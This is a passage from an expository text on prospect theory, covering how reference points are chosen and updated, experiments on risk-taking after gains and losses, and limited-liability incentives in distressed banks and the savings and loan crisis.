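The agent in the earlier examples was 100 behind only because each example set its reference point 100 above its position. Prospect theory has no fixed rule for setting the reference point, and the rules researchers have proposed often differ on whether the same person is ahead or behind.

### The candidates

The simplest candidate for the reference point is the status quo, meaning whatever a person has now, but it fits some situations badly. Collins, in *Reference dependence*, asks whether the owner of a bike shop feels a loss with every bike he sells. A status quo reference point would also make gambling for resurrection rare. A trader who measures gains and losses from what she has now has no past loss to recover, so she would seek risk only when every option would lose her money.

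An investor may naturally use the purchase price as her reference point instead of the current price. *Reference Point Adaptation* (Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2007) describes someone who buys a stock at $30, sees it drop to $20 and expects it to rise or fall by $5 with equal probability. She keeps the stock if her reference point is still the $30 she paid, and sells if it has moved to $20.

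Investors can measure gains and losses from a past peak instead of the purchase price. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto, Takayanagi et al., 2025) gives the example of an investor who buys a stock at $300 and sees it climb to $400 before falling back to $350. She is $50 above the purchase price but $50 below the peak. The paper tested language models in a similar position, holding a stock worth more than they had paid. GPT-4o placed 3 buy orders in 100 trials when the price was at a new high and 15 when it had fallen from a higher peak. Qwen-2.5 placed 14 and 13, so the peak made no visible difference. Hashimoto et al. attribute GPT-4o's shift to loss aversion measured from the peak, but a model that treated a price below the peak as a bargain would also have bought more often.

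A goal can put someone in the loss domain even if they have lost nothing. Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as reference points*, argue that people judge outcomes against a goal as prospect theory describes, with loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity. Suppose a woman who usually does 25 sit-ups aims for 30 and stops at 28. She has done 3 more than usual but sees the result as a loss of 2. Each sit-up matters more to her as she approaches 30, and much less once she has passed it. People with several goals may be harder to satisfy than this suggests. *Multiple Goals as Reference Points* found, in four studies of academic and fitness goals, that reaching one goal and missing the other felt worse than the sum of how each outcome felt on its own.

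The most developed proposal comes from Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, who take the reference point to be what a person recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 has lost, whatever she earned before. They write the utility of an outcome c, given an expected outcome r, as

u(c|r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here m is the ordinary utility she gets from what she consumes, and μ is a curve with the properties of prospect theory's value function. The second term adds the pleasure or pain of doing better or worse than expected. If she was unsure what to expect, she compares the outcome with each possibility, weighted by its probability. Someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and receives $50 feels partly a gain of $50 and partly a loss of $50, and the loss weighs more. Kőszegi and Rabin also require expectations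 to be realistic, so her reference point cannot be the result of a plan that she would abandon when the time came.

*Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, by the same two economists, applies the model to a person who faces an even chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. If she expected to pay nothing, both options are losses, and she turns the insurance down. If she expected to pay the $55, the premium no longer feels like a loss. Going without insurance then gives her an even chance of doing $55 better or $45 worse than expected. If losses count twice as much as gains, that gamble is worth −17.5 to her, so she buys the insurance.

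She might also have expected to gamble. If we count only gains and losses, with losses again counted double, paying the premium is then worth −32.5 and taking the risk −25, so she takes the risk. The model therefore predicts that people gamble mainly when a loss has surprised them or when they already expected to take a risk. A person who has had time to prepare for a certain loss should accept it. Preparing takes time because Kőszegi and Rabin assume that feelings lag behind beliefs. Someone who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-expected $100 will not arrive still counts it as lost. They cite some evidence from the television game *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants rejected better offers after several rounds of bad news.

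Kőszegi and Rabin's model gives less support to the idea that people behind their expectations will take catastrophic gambles. Over losses, ordinary utility m curves the opposite way from gain-loss utility μ, because each lost dollar hurts more as a person becomes poorer. For modest sums m is nearly straight, so μ determines the choice, but for very large sums m tends to dominate. Kőszegi and Rabin show that the reference point then has little effect on the choice, under conditions they consider reasonable.

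The last candidate for the reference point is the sure option on offer. Mellers and Yin tested it on a well-known problem in which a disease threatens 600 lives. When they described the safe programme as saving 200 people, 82% of participants preferred it to a gamble, but when they described it as letting 400 die, 63% chose the gamble. The usual explanation is that the wording moves the reference point from nobody saved to nobody dead. Mellers and Yin instead keep the reference point at the safe programme and argue that the wording changes how people feel about it. Their account predicted 83% of the choices, against 73% for prospect theory. However, it used each participant's own ratings of the two options, while prospect theory made one prediction for everyone who read the same wording. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the ratings rather than from the choice of reference point.

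Experiments have not settled which reference point people use. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) list five studies that agree with Kőszegi and Rabin's model and three that do not, and warn that other rules may also fit the results of those five. People may also differ in the reference point they use. In *Reference Point Formation*, Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues compared three possible reference points in a risky task. They found that participants most often used the status quo, then the earnings the experimenter had told them to expect, and then the average expected earnings of their peers.

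### One choice from four reference points

Suppose an agent has 900 and can keep it or flip a fair coin for 800 or 1,000. The table gives the value of each option under the 1992 estimates, using true probabilities. The last column gives the sure amount the agent would find as good as the flip.

| Reference point | Value of keeping 900 | Value of flipping | Choice | Sure amount equal to the flip |
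|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 57.5 | 53.0 | Keep | 891 |
| 900 | 0 | −36.0 | Keep | 877 |
| 1,000 | −129.5 | −119.1 | Flip | 909 |
| 2,000 | −1,068.1 | −1,067.6 | Flip, barely | 900.5 |

An agent that has 900 could reasonably measure gains and losses from that amount, from the 800 it held last week, from its peak of 1,000, or from its target of 2,000. It refuses the flip if its reference point is 800 or 900, but would give up 9 to take the flip if its reference point is 1,000. It switches from refusing to accepting at a reference point of about 966, so being slightly behind is not enough to overcome loss aversion.

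If the reference point moves up to 2,000, the agent loses nearly all its appetite for this flip. It is now 1,100 behind, and winning 100 would hardly narrow the gap. As in the earlier examples, a bet of a given size appeals most when winning would bring the agent exactly back to its reference point.

A distant goal can still lead an agent to take large risks if the agent can choose the size of the gamble. Suppose it has 900, which is 1,100 short of its goal, and can flip a coin for 2,000 or a debt of 200. The flip again offers either full recovery or a deficit twice as large. The agent values this flip at 999, so it would give up 99 of its 900 to take it. That is 9% of the deficit, the same proportion as when it was 100 behind, so gambles that grow in proportion to the deficit remain equally attractive however far behind the agent is. An agent with a distant goal may look cautious while only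 small bets are available.

### How fast the reference point follows events

A common way to model a moving reference point is to shift it part of the way towards each new outcome:

r(t+1) = r(t) + h(x(t) − r(t))

Here r(t) is the reference point in period t, x(t) is the agent's position and h is a number between 0 and 1. If h = 0, the reference point never moves, and if h = 1, it moves to the agent's latest position every period.

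If h = 0, the agent that has fallen from 1,000 to 900 and stays there remains 100 behind forever, and it would accept the coin flip in every period. If h = 0.2, the reference point closes a fifth of the remaining gap each period, dropping to 980, then 964, then 951. By the second period the reference point is below the switching point of 966, so the agent refuses the flip even though it is still 64 behind. It is 33 behind after five periods and 11 behind after ten, but the gap never fully closes while its position stays at 900. If the agent instead earns 5 per period, it gets ahead of its reference point in the eighth period with h = 0.2, but needs 20 periods to draw level with h = 0.

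Arkes and colleagues tried to measure the shift by asking finance students at Ohio State University about a stock bought at $30. Some learned that it had risen to $36 and named the price a month later that would make them as happy as that rise had. Their average answer was $40.24. If equal happiness means an equal distance from the reference point, their reference point had risen by $4.24. Others learned that the price had fallen to $24, and they said on average that a further fall to $21.49 would make them just as sad. On the same assumption, their reference point had dropped by only $2.51. As a share of the price change, the reference point moved by about 0.71 after the gain and 0.42 after the loss, which are the estimates of h.

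They then ran an experiment with real money and 100 students. Each student held stocks bought at $20 that had moved to $26 or $14. A coin flip would next move the price up or down by $4, and the student stated the lowest price at which she would sell before the flip. After a fall to $14, someone who still counts from $20 should seek risk and ask for more than $14, while someone who has adjusted to $14 should accept less, so the asking price reveals the reference point. On average, the reference point shifted by $5.75 after the $6 gain and $5.13 after the $6 loss. The difference was still statistically significant, but both shifts were nearly complete.

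Those two methods give very different estimates of how far people adapt to a loss, which is the number that matters most for an agent that is behind. By the next look, people had adapted to 42% of a loss according to the first method and 86% according to the second. The second figure also depends on an assumed value function with an exponent of 0.2, which is far more curved than the usual estimates. Arkes and colleagues chose it because, with a gentler curve, some asking prices fit no reference point. The asymmetry ran in the same direction under both methods, but its size and the overall speed of adaptation remain uncertain. In both studies, the shift was also larger when students imagined or carried out a sale and repurchase at the same price, which suggests that settling a loss helps to reset the reference point.

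Arkes and colleagues use diminishing sensitivity to explain why people adapt more to gains than to losses. Losing 2, resetting the reference point, and then losing 8 hurts more than losing 10 at once, so people have a motive to leave the reference point where it was and add new losses to the old one. With gains, they have a motive to reset it and count each gain separately. Arkes and colleagues concede that this explanation alone would predict no adaptation to losses, and they suppose that a sense of reality forces people to adjust anyway.

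The reference point rises faster than it falls, so it stays high when prices fluctuate. Suppose a stock alternates each month between $24 and $36. If the questionnaire's two rates applied every month, an investor's reference point would average about $32, although the price averages $30. She would feel behind on average without having lost anything. Arkes and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain an experiment by Gneezy in which the past peak best predicted when people sold.

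A study of longer price histories casts doubt on both the past peak as a reference point and the adaptation rule. In *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007) showed 63 invented price paths to 55 students in Mannheim. The students imagined that they had bought the stock just before a holiday and could not trade while away. They then named the selling price at which they would feel neither happy nor unhappy. Some pairs of paths differed in only one respect, such as the purchase price. Across all the answers, the purchase price had a weight of about 47%, the current price about 24% and the average of all the prices about 30%. The past peak had almost no effect.

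Under the adaptation rule, the purchase price loses weight with each new price. With h = 0.2, its weight is 33% after five new prices and about 1% after twenty. The rule also gives each intermediate price less weight than the one that follows it, but the order of the intermediate prices had no systematic effect on the students' answers. *Reference-Point Formation and Updating*, the published version of the study, concludes that reference prices are "not recursive", meaning that a person does not just update her last reference point with the latest price, but seems to go back to the beginning of the price sequence. If so, an old loss may affect her for longer than the rule implies. However, the students were looking back over only a few imagined days, so the 47% can't be taken as a forecast for a loss that is years old.

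### What a designer decides

The designer of an artificial agent can choose where its reference point starts and how it moves. A fixed goal far above the agent's likely results keeps it in the loss domain for as long as it runs. This may help if the agent can improve its position by working harder, but it is dangerous if the agent can find gambles as large as its deficit. Limiting the size of its bets would remove most of the effect, since the agent in the table valued an ordinary flip at only half a unit more than a sure 900 when its reference point was 2,000. The danger is harder to see if the agent sets its own goal, as language models sometimes do. In firms, managers' aspiration levels create a similar danger.

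Fast adaptation removes the motive to gamble for recovery, because the agent soon measures gains and losses from its reduced position. It also removes the motive to recover by legitimate means, and it can hide slow losses. Suppose an agent loses 10 every period and h = 0.2. Its reference point falls with it and settles 50 above its position. After a hundred periods the agent has lost 1,000 but counts itself only 50 behind, which would neither alarm it nor drive it to gamble.

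An investor may take more risk after a gain even when the reference point adapts. In the trading model of Shi, Cui and colleagues, in *Dynamic trading with reference point adaptation and loss aversion*, the best holding of a risky stock is V-shaped in past results, so the investor takes more risk after large gains as well as after large losses. The steepness of each arm depends on how far the reference point has moved.

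If an agent's reference point rises with every new best result and never falls, the agent counts any drop from its best result as a loss, even when it is still ahead of where it started. An agent that has grown 1,000 into 1,400 and then slips to 1,300 is 100 below its reference point. It will accept a coin flip for 1,200 or 1,400 as readily as an agent that has fallen from 1,000 to 900 will accept one for 800 or 1,000. Some designers might still want such a reference point because it would keep the agent improving.

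The ratchet also puts an agent behind most of the time. If an agent's position goes up or down by 1 with each flip of a fair coin, then after 100 flips it has about a 46% chance of being below its starting point, but a 92% chance of being below its best position so far. An agent that gambles only when it is behind would therefore have roughly twice as many occasions to gamble if it measured from its best position, even with the same flips. The faster adaptation to gains that Arkes and colleagues found works as a weak ratchet, so an agent designed to imitate people will show some of this effect.

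### Can a free reference point explain anything?

An observer can explain an agent's choice to flip the coin for 800 or 1,000 by saying that its reference point is 1,000, and its refusal by saying that its reference point is 900. Critics can fairly object that a theory with such freedom explains every choice after the fact and predicts none. Some support for this objection comes from researchers who use the theory. Kőszegi and Rabin note that models using the status quo, an earlier status quo or the value of the chosen gamble as the reference point make "mutually inconsistent predictions". Baucells and colleagues call reference points barely measurable. They add that any test of the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell winning stocks and keep losing ones, also tests where the researcher has placed the reference point. A researcher can therefore always blame a failed test on that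 placement.

A researcher's freedom to choose the reference point has limits if the rest of the theory stays fixed. For example, an agent may keep 900 or take a gamble that pays either 800 or 1,000. With the 1992 value function and true probabilities, the agent should refuse if the chance of 1,000 is below about 46% and accept if it is above about 70%, wherever the reference point lies. Someone who gambled at 30% would contradict this version of the theory. But either choice can fit the theory in the wide range between these limits, which includes a fair coin toss. Adding the 1992 probability weights lowers the first limit to about 36%, and a researcher who may also adjust the curvature for each person can explain still more choices.

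A better defence is to commit to a rule before looking at the choices. Kőszegi and Rabin built their model partly for this purpose. It derives the reference point from a person's circumstances, and they think it leaves the researcher almost nothing to adjust, though they admit that he must still judge which expectations count as recent. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, in *Searching for the reference point*, instead put the main theories into one general model and designed an experiment, with payoffs of up to a week's salary, to separate the reference point rule from the other parameters.

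Asking people directly also helps, but the answer depends on the question. When Baucells and colleagues asked students in a pretest for the price that would be "neither a gain nor a loss", they almost always named the purchase price. The mixture of purchase price, current price and average appeared only when they were asked about feeling happy or unhappy. A claim that someone gambled because he was behind is therefore weak if the gamble is the only evidence for his reference point. It is much stronger if a recorded target, a purchase price or a stated expectation fixed the reference point beforehand, and strongest for an artificial agent whose designer wrote the reference point into its objective.

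## What people do after losing

We would expect a person who still compares her outcomes with what she had before a loss to take more risk, but not someone who has accepted the loss. Studies of people who have just lost money report both reactions. Which one occurs seems to depend largely on whether the loss is final and whether the next bet could win it back.

### Bets that could erase the loss

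Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, offered people gambles after an earlier gain or loss, partly with real money. According to a summary on the trading blog Reading the Markets, *Risk aversion, gambling with the house's money, and playing long shots* (2009), 60% of people who had just lost $30 turned down an even chance of winning or losing $9, while 77% of those who had just won $30 took it. Thaler and Johnson call this willingness to gamble with winnings the house-money effect. Until a gambler has lost all his winnings, he treats each loss as a reduction in his gain, which hurts less than losing his own money.

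About 70% of people who had lost took a bet when it could wipe out the whole loss. Thaler and Johnson call this the break-even effect. *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* describes it as an exception, since in most other cases a loss made people less willing to gamble.

The value function explains part of this. With the 1992 estimates and true probabilities, the $9 bet is worth less than 20 cents to someone who is $30 down and still measures his losses from where he started. A bet that could win back the full $30 appeals to him much more, as in the earlier examples.

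Thaler and Johnson also discuss why racetrack gamblers who are losing tend to back long shots at the end of the day. Someone who is $30 behind could bet $30 on an even-money favourite, but they argue that a $2 bet at 15 to 1 is a more attractive way to get even because it risks little more money. If both bets have fair odds and the gambler overweights small probabilities, the 1992 estimates instead predict a slight preference for the $30 bet. That bet is as good to him as cutting his loss to about $24, while the $2 bet is as good as cutting it to about $26, so he should prefer either one to going home. A gambler who chooses the $2 bet may therefore mind further losses more than the flattening value function implies.

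Evidence from professionals is mixed. Coval and Shumway (2005) found that futures traders in Chicago took less risk in the afternoon if they had made money in the morning, and more if they had lost money (reported in Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, *Closing a mental account*, 2020). But Frino and colleagues (2008) found the reverse in a similar setting, so the Chicago result can't be taken as a general rule about traders.

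*Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* found that experienced players became less cautious after losing a big pot, apparently because they hoped for lucky cards that would erase the loss. The study covered 346 online players, about half of whom won or lost more than $200,000 in total, according to Mujcic and Powdthavee (2022) in *How Do Humans Respond to Huge Financial Losses?* Looser play after a bad hand could also come from anger rather than hope of breaking even.

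A study of the 2011 Brisbane floods examined risk-taking after losses unrelated to gambling. ZEW, a German economic research institute, summarizes a talk on it by the economist Benno Torgler. The study used the edges of the flood as a natural experiment. Homeowners chose between $10 and a scratch card with a small chance of winning $500,000. Flood victims who faced large losses in property value were 50% more likely to choose the card. This fits the break-even effect, since $10 would do almost nothing for someone whose house had lost much of its value, while $500,000 might cover the whole loss. However, the victims gave up only $10 for the card, so their choice does not show that they would have staked their remaining savings on similar odds.

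### Losses that nobody can win back

Mujcic and Powdthavee studied much larger losses on a British television game show, *The £100k Drop*. Each pair of contestants starts with £100,000 in cash, in 40 bundles of £2,500, and faces seven multiple-choice questions. For each question, the pair has to place all its remaining money on the possible answers, leaving at least one answer empty. Money on a wrong answer falls through a trapdoor and is lost. The pair keeps whatever remains after the last question, but cannot leave early or win any money back.

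Contestants can reduce their risk by spreading their money over several answers, but this usually lowers the average amount they keep. Suppose a pair has £50,000 left and thinks one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. If they put everything on the first answer, they keep £30,000 on average but have a 40% chance of losing it all. If they split the money equally between the two, they keep £25,000 for certain.

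The study covers 177 pairs and 851 decisions. It measures how evenly each pair spread its money, on a scale from 0 (all on one answer) to 1. After a loss of £10,000, pairs scored about 6 percentage points higher in the next round. After losing half or more of their money, they scored about 13 points higher. These estimates compare each pair with itself in other rounds, adjusting for the money it had left, how it had spread its money before and how hard each round was.

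If contestants had kept £100,000 as their reference point, every possible result would have counted as a loss, and a convex value function would have made them seek risk instead of avoiding it. A pair that weighed the odds accurately should then have put everything on the most likely answer. Mujcic and Powdthavee favour a model by Barberis, Huang and Santos (2001) in which loss aversion grows after a loss, so people who have just lost a lot become especially afraid of losing more.

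A pair that had just put money on a wrong answer might also have spread its money more cautiously because it trusted its own knowledge less, even if its attitude to risk had not changed. The contestants were also playing under time pressure in front of a studio audience, and Mujcic and Powdthavee acknowledge that anxiety can make people more cautious.

The evidence is weakest for the most desperate contestants. Pairs with very little money left spread it less than others did, perhaps because they felt they had nothing to lose, or perhaps just because they had too few £2,500 bundles to spread. Mujcic and Powdthavee had too few such cases to distinguish between these explanations.

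### Paper losses and realized losses

In *The Realization Effect*, Imas (2016) argues that people take more risk after a paper loss (one on a position that is still open) and less after a realized loss (one settled by a transfer of money). He calls this difference the realization effect.

His explanation relies on mental accounting, the habit of sorting money into separate accounts by its source or purpose. People judge the results within an account together, so while it is open, they combine the earlier loss with the next bet, and a win can cancel the loss. Once they hand over the money, the account closes, their reference point moves to what they have left, and they judge the next bet by itself.

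Imas tested whether handing over lost money changes how much people bet next, using a game that Merkle and colleagues later repeated. Each participant received $8 and could bet up to $2 in each of four rounds. A bet had a one-in-six chance of paying seven times the stake. After the third round, one group handed the experimenter whatever they had lost, while the other group kept their money until the end. Among people who had lost all three rounds, those who had not yet paid raised their next bet by 23 cents on average, while those who had paid cut theirs by 15 cents.

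An example shows how closing the account could produce this. Suppose someone has lost three 80-cent bets and is $2.40 down. Winning a 40-cent bet would bring her back to exactly zero. If the account is still open, stopping has a value of −4.86 under the 1992 estimates, including probability weighting, and betting has a value of −3.90, so she bets. If she has paid the $2.40 and now measures gains and losses from what she has left, stopping has a value of 0 and betting has a value of −0.19, so she stops. Most real participants reacted less sharply and kept betting after they had paid, but in smaller amounts.

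The bets in this game were favorable, returning about $1.17 on average for each dollar staked, so people who raised their bets after a loss were not gambling for resurrection in the strict sense. The game shows how settling a loss changes people's appetite for risk, but not how bad a bet they would accept to recover.

Merkle and colleagues ran the same game in Mannheim with 203 participants and stakes in euros. Of the 115 who had lost money by the end of the third round, those with paper losses raised their average bet from 78 to 82 cents, while those who had paid their losses cut theirs from 80 to 68. The 16-cent gap between these changes was less than half the original gap and was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). When Merkle and colleagues combined their data with Imas's, the gap was 24 cents and clearly significant.

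The realization effect also appeared after gains. People who had won but not yet collected their winnings raised their bets, while those who had collected them bet less, with a significant gap of 22 cents. Across all participants, the gap was 18 cents and highly significant. The result for gains fits the house-money effect. Of the 12 people with small uncollected winnings, 11 bet no more than they had won.

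The replication supports the claim about realized losses better than the claim about paper losses. People with paper losses hardly raised their bets after the third round, and were still betting less than the 98 cents they had bet in the first. Merkle and colleagues suggest that these people had no need to bet more, because a sevenfold payout could already bring them back to even. People who had paid their losses bet 22 cents less than they had in the first round, so settling the loss seems to have made them more cautious than they were at the start, as it did the contestants on *The £100k Drop*.

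The effect can also depend on how people settle the loss. In an online version of the game, participants couldn't hand over cash, so they typed the word "closed" to transfer money between accounts. Merkle and colleagues reproduced the original result with this method, but the result was fragile under modest changes to the design. How they described the final round also affected whether people bet more or less.

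### Odds and payouts

The die game has positive skew, meaning it offers a small chance of a large win and a large chance of a smaller loss. Merkle and colleagues repeated it with two other bets that had nearly the same average return but better odds and smaller payouts. The gap in the table is the average change in bets among people with unsettled results minus the average change among people who had settled.

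| Chance of winning | Payout per euro | Gap after losses | Gap after gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | €7.00 | 16 cents | 22 cents |
| 1 in 2 | €2.33 | 8 cents | −3 cents |
| 5 in 6 | €1.40 | 5 cents | 0 cents |

None of the gaps in the last two rows is statistically significant, and Merkle and colleagues conclude that the realization effect requires positive skew. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Only 37 people had losses in the game with even odds, and 70 in the game with a five-in-six chance. The reported test statistics imply 95% intervals of roughly −22 to 38 cents for the first group and −23 to 33 cents for the second, so an effect of 16 cents could easily have gone unnoticed in either game. These participants were also betting about €1.50 or more of the €2 limit before the final round, so they had little room to raise their bets. However, Merkle and colleagues cite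 a study by Nielsen that used a different method and also found no realization effect for negatively skewed gambles, which offer a large chance of a small win and a small chance of a larger loss.

The game with even odds gives some evidence of why skew might matter. Of the 22 people with paper losses, those who could still break even in the last round raised their bets by 11 cents on average, while those who had lost too much to do so cut theirs by 38 cents. The difference was not significant in such a small group, but it matches what Thaler and Johnson found. Unlike many bets with short odds, a bet with long odds can pay enough to cover almost any earlier loss in the game.

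Slot machines also offer large wins at long odds. In *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking*, Flepp, Meier and Franck (2021) used the records of individual gamblers in a casino. They treated results during a visit as paper gains and losses, and assumed that leaving the casino settled them. Within a visit, people took more risk after both losses and gains, especially large ones. Large losses from earlier visits made them more cautious, while smaller losses and gains had no effect. According to Mujcic and Powdthavee, the caution appeared after losses of more than about 800 Swiss francs, while the average loss was about 30.

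In these records, people betting real money reacted differently to losses within a visit than to losses from earlier visits. But leaving a casino also gives a gambler time to calm down, and a very large loss may leave him with less to spend on his next visit. People also took more risk after gains, so being behind cannot be the only reason they bet more as a visit goes on.

### Planning to stop and then continuing

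Barberis's model predicts that a gambler will plan to stop if he loses but change his mind once he is behind. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* by comparing people's plans with what they then did.

They first used records of 187,521 traders at an online brokerage from 2013 to 2015. The traders mostly bet on exchange rates, using contracts that paid the difference between an opening and a closing price. The brokerage required them to set two limits whenever they opened a position. One would close the position automatically after a certain gain and the other after a certain loss, but traders could change either limit later or close the position themselves.

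Traders most often planned to cut their losses. About 46% usually set the loss limit closer to the opening price than the gain limit, 32% usually did the opposite, and 22% usually kept the two at equal distances, which was the default. But once a position was losing money, they most often moved the loss limit further away. When a position was making money, they most often closed it before it reached the gain limit.

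These changes reversed the typical plan. Most traders used borrowed money, which magnified their gains and losses. Allowing for this, the median position started with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit. By the time traders closed their positions, the median loss limit was 5.46 points larger than the gain limit.

The traders therefore lost money on fewer than 40% of their positions, but their losses were much larger than their gains. Their original limits would have produced many small losses and some larger wins. They ended up instead with something closer to a rare-catastrophe gamble, which they had never chosen at the start. Heimer and colleagues also cite evidence that active private traders lose money on average in this market, so holding on to a losing position was probably a bad bet as well as a risky one.

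A trader may move her loss limit because she has learned something new about the currency. To rule out this explanation, Heimer and colleagues ran experiments with fair coin flips and known odds. In the main experiment, participants could bet 50 cents on each of up to 26 flips. One group decided after every flip whether to continue. Another group first set binding limits on how much they would win or lose before stopping.

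Of those who set binding limits and chose to play, 84% set a lower limit for losses than for gains, and only 7% did the reverse. Their average gain limit was more than three times their average loss limit. By contrast, people who decided flip by flip were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first flip than after winning it. Chance decided who won that flip, so differences in character between winners and losers cannot easily explain the result.

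Some people seemed to foresee the problem, since they were 13 percentage points more likely to start playing if they could bind themselves to a plan. But they did not foresee it fully. In another version, participants who set limits they were free to ignore were just as willing to start as those with binding limits, and most of them then broke their plans. A non-binding limit, such as a stop-loss rule that people can ignore, may therefore draw them into risks they would otherwise have avoided.

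### When people chase losses

Loss chasing means continuing to bet, or betting more, to win back losses. Participants in the coin-flip experiment kept playing after losing even though a coin flip has no skew, while Merkle and colleagues saw no chasing in their game with even odds. The coin-flip experiment recorded whether people kept playing, and the other recorded how much they bet. A participant who lost the first 50-cent flip could get back to even with one more win, but after three rounds of the other game, many participants had lost more than the last bet could recover.

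Positive skew is therefore probably not essential for loss chasing, but it lets people win back larger losses with smaller stakes. People are most likely to chase losses when the loss is not yet settled, they can still recover it, and the bet offers a small chance of a large win. It is less clear how much each condition matters by itself. On *The £100k Drop*, for example, every loss was both settled and impossible to win back, so either condition could have caused the caution that followed.

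Chasing losses does not always put much money at risk. A racetrack gambler who can get even with a $2 bet will lose only $2 more if it fails. Someone risks more when he has no cheap long shot and has to stake as much as he has already lost, or when he can keep a losing position open and let the loss grow. The currency traders kept their losing positions open by moving their loss limits. A rogue trader who hides his losses from his employer also keeps the account open, though fear of losing his job could make him gamble even if he had no wish to break even.

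## Incentives as a rival explanation: banks, traders and leaders at war

A rogue trader who expects to be fired if his employer discovers his losses has little to fear from losing more, since he would be fired whether he had lost $10 million or $20 million. The owners of a failing bank and the leader of a country that is losing a war can face similar choices. If someone else bears the further losses, a bad gamble can be in their interest regardless of how they feel about losing.

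### Limited liability as an option

Under limited liability, a decision-maker bears losses only up to a cap, and others bear the rest. Shareholders can lose everything they invested in a company, but they do not have to pay its remaining debts. If a bank has assets worth A and debts of D, its owners are left with

max(A − D, 0)

A call option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price, pays off in the same way. The holder profits if the market price rises above the fixed price and otherwise lets the option lapse. Larger price swings make the option more valuable because they increase his possible gain but not his possible loss. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, trace the application of this idea to indebted firms back to Jensen and Meckling and to Galai and Masulis. Galai and Masulis showed in 1976 that shareholders can gain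 at their lenders' expense by making the firm's assets riskier.

Suppose a bank has assets of 95 and debts of 100. Its owners can close it now or take a gamble with a 10% chance of leaving it with assets of 150 and a 90% chance of leaving it with 60.

| | Close now | Gamble, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the assets | 95 | 69 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 5 |
| Creditors receive | 95 | 64 |

The gamble loses 26 on average, but the owners gain 5 because the creditors lose 31. Even very cautious owners would accept it, since they get nothing if the bank closes and cannot end up with less.

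An owner who had to pay the bank's debts himself would refuse the gamble. Closing would leave him 5 behind, while gambling would leave him either 50 ahead or 40 behind. With the 1992 estimates for prospect theory, closing has a value of −9.3 and gambling a value of −48.9, or −39.0 with probability weighting. Under limited liability, by contrast, the owners of an insolvent bank would accept any gamble with some chance of lifting the assets above 100, however small the chance and however much the creditors could lose.

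The owners have this incentive even before the bank is insolvent. If its assets were worth 104, the owners would have 4 to lose and would still prefer the gamble, which is worth 5 to them. At 110 they would refuse it. But they might accept a different gamble while the bank is ahead. If it has assets of 105, it might have a 99% chance of earning another 1 and a 1% chance of losing everything. Taking that gamble lowers the average value of the assets by 0.06 but raises the owners' average payoff from 5 to 5.94. Limited liability can therefore also reward gambles with a small chance of catastrophe, although this is not gambling for resurrection because the bank is not behind. An artificial agent has a similar incentive if its reward cannot fall below some minimum.

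Creditors who foresee such gambles will charge more interest or withdraw their money. Depositors have little reason to do either if the government insures them. Merton showed in 1977 that deposit insurance works like a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. In the example, the insurer must pay 5 if the bank closes now and 36 on average if it gambles. If every bank pays the same premium, a bank can increase the value of its insurance at no extra cost by taking more risk.

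Other incentives discourage gambling. Suppose the bank with assets of 104 also expects future profits worth 10, which it will lose if it fails. Carrying on is then worth 14 to the owners, while the gamble is worth only 6. Managers may also be more cautious than shareholders because a failure could end their careers, and supervisors can restrict or close a weak bank.

The option argument also predicts that owners will not put new money into an insolvent bank. If they paid 5 into the bank in the table and then closed it, the creditors would get the full 100 and the owners nothing back. Owners who follow this incentive would therefore avoid raising capital when their bank is in trouble, pay themselves dividends while they can, and let the bank take more risk.

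### The savings and loan crisis

American savings and loans, or thrifts, are the classic example. They used short-term deposits to fund long-term, fixed-rate mortgages, so they lost heavily when interest rates rose sharply around 1980. DeGennaro, Lang and Thomson (1991), in *Troubled Savings and Loan Institutions*, describe how regulators let many insolvent thrifts stay open in the hope that rates would fall. Between 1980 and 1986, regulators cut the required ratio of capital to assets from about 5% to almost zero. New laws also let thrifts make more commercial and consumer loans. The government employed fewer examiners and charged every thrift the same rate for deposit insurance, regardless of risk.

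DeGennaro and his co-authors followed the 300 largest thrifts that had too little capital at the end of 1979. Ten years later, 13% had recovered and 55% had failed or merged. The rest were still operating with less capital than the 1979 rules required. The thrifts that later recovered behaved much like the others in the early 1980s, but by the middle of the decade they were minimizing risk, while the others were growing fast and taking more risk.

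If the survivors had taken the same gambles and been luckier, the two groups should have looked alike throughout. The difference between them suggests that the risky strategy mostly failed, but it does not show why some thrifts chose it. Falling interest rates may have helped some thrifts more than others, giving their owners more to lose and so more reason to be careful.

Fraud and incompetence also contributed. When regulators closed Vernon Savings and Loan in Texas in 1987, 96% of its loans were in default. However, DeGennaro and colleagues found no evidence that managers of unsuccessful thrifts spent more on perks than managers of successful ones. They also cite Brewer's study of thrifts that adopted riskier strategies, which found that shares of already risky thrifts earned higher returns than shares of safer thrifts that made similar changes, as we would expect if shareholders were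 gaining at the insurer's expense. Sharma found that many thrifts cut their risk-taking after the government stopped assisting failed institutions, which also suggests that incentives mattered.

### Distressed banks that became safer

After the crisis, many economists came to expect troubled banks to gamble. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) quote a 2004 statement that such gambling is typical of distressed banks, then test this belief with the accounts of American commercial banks, a group that excludes thrifts.

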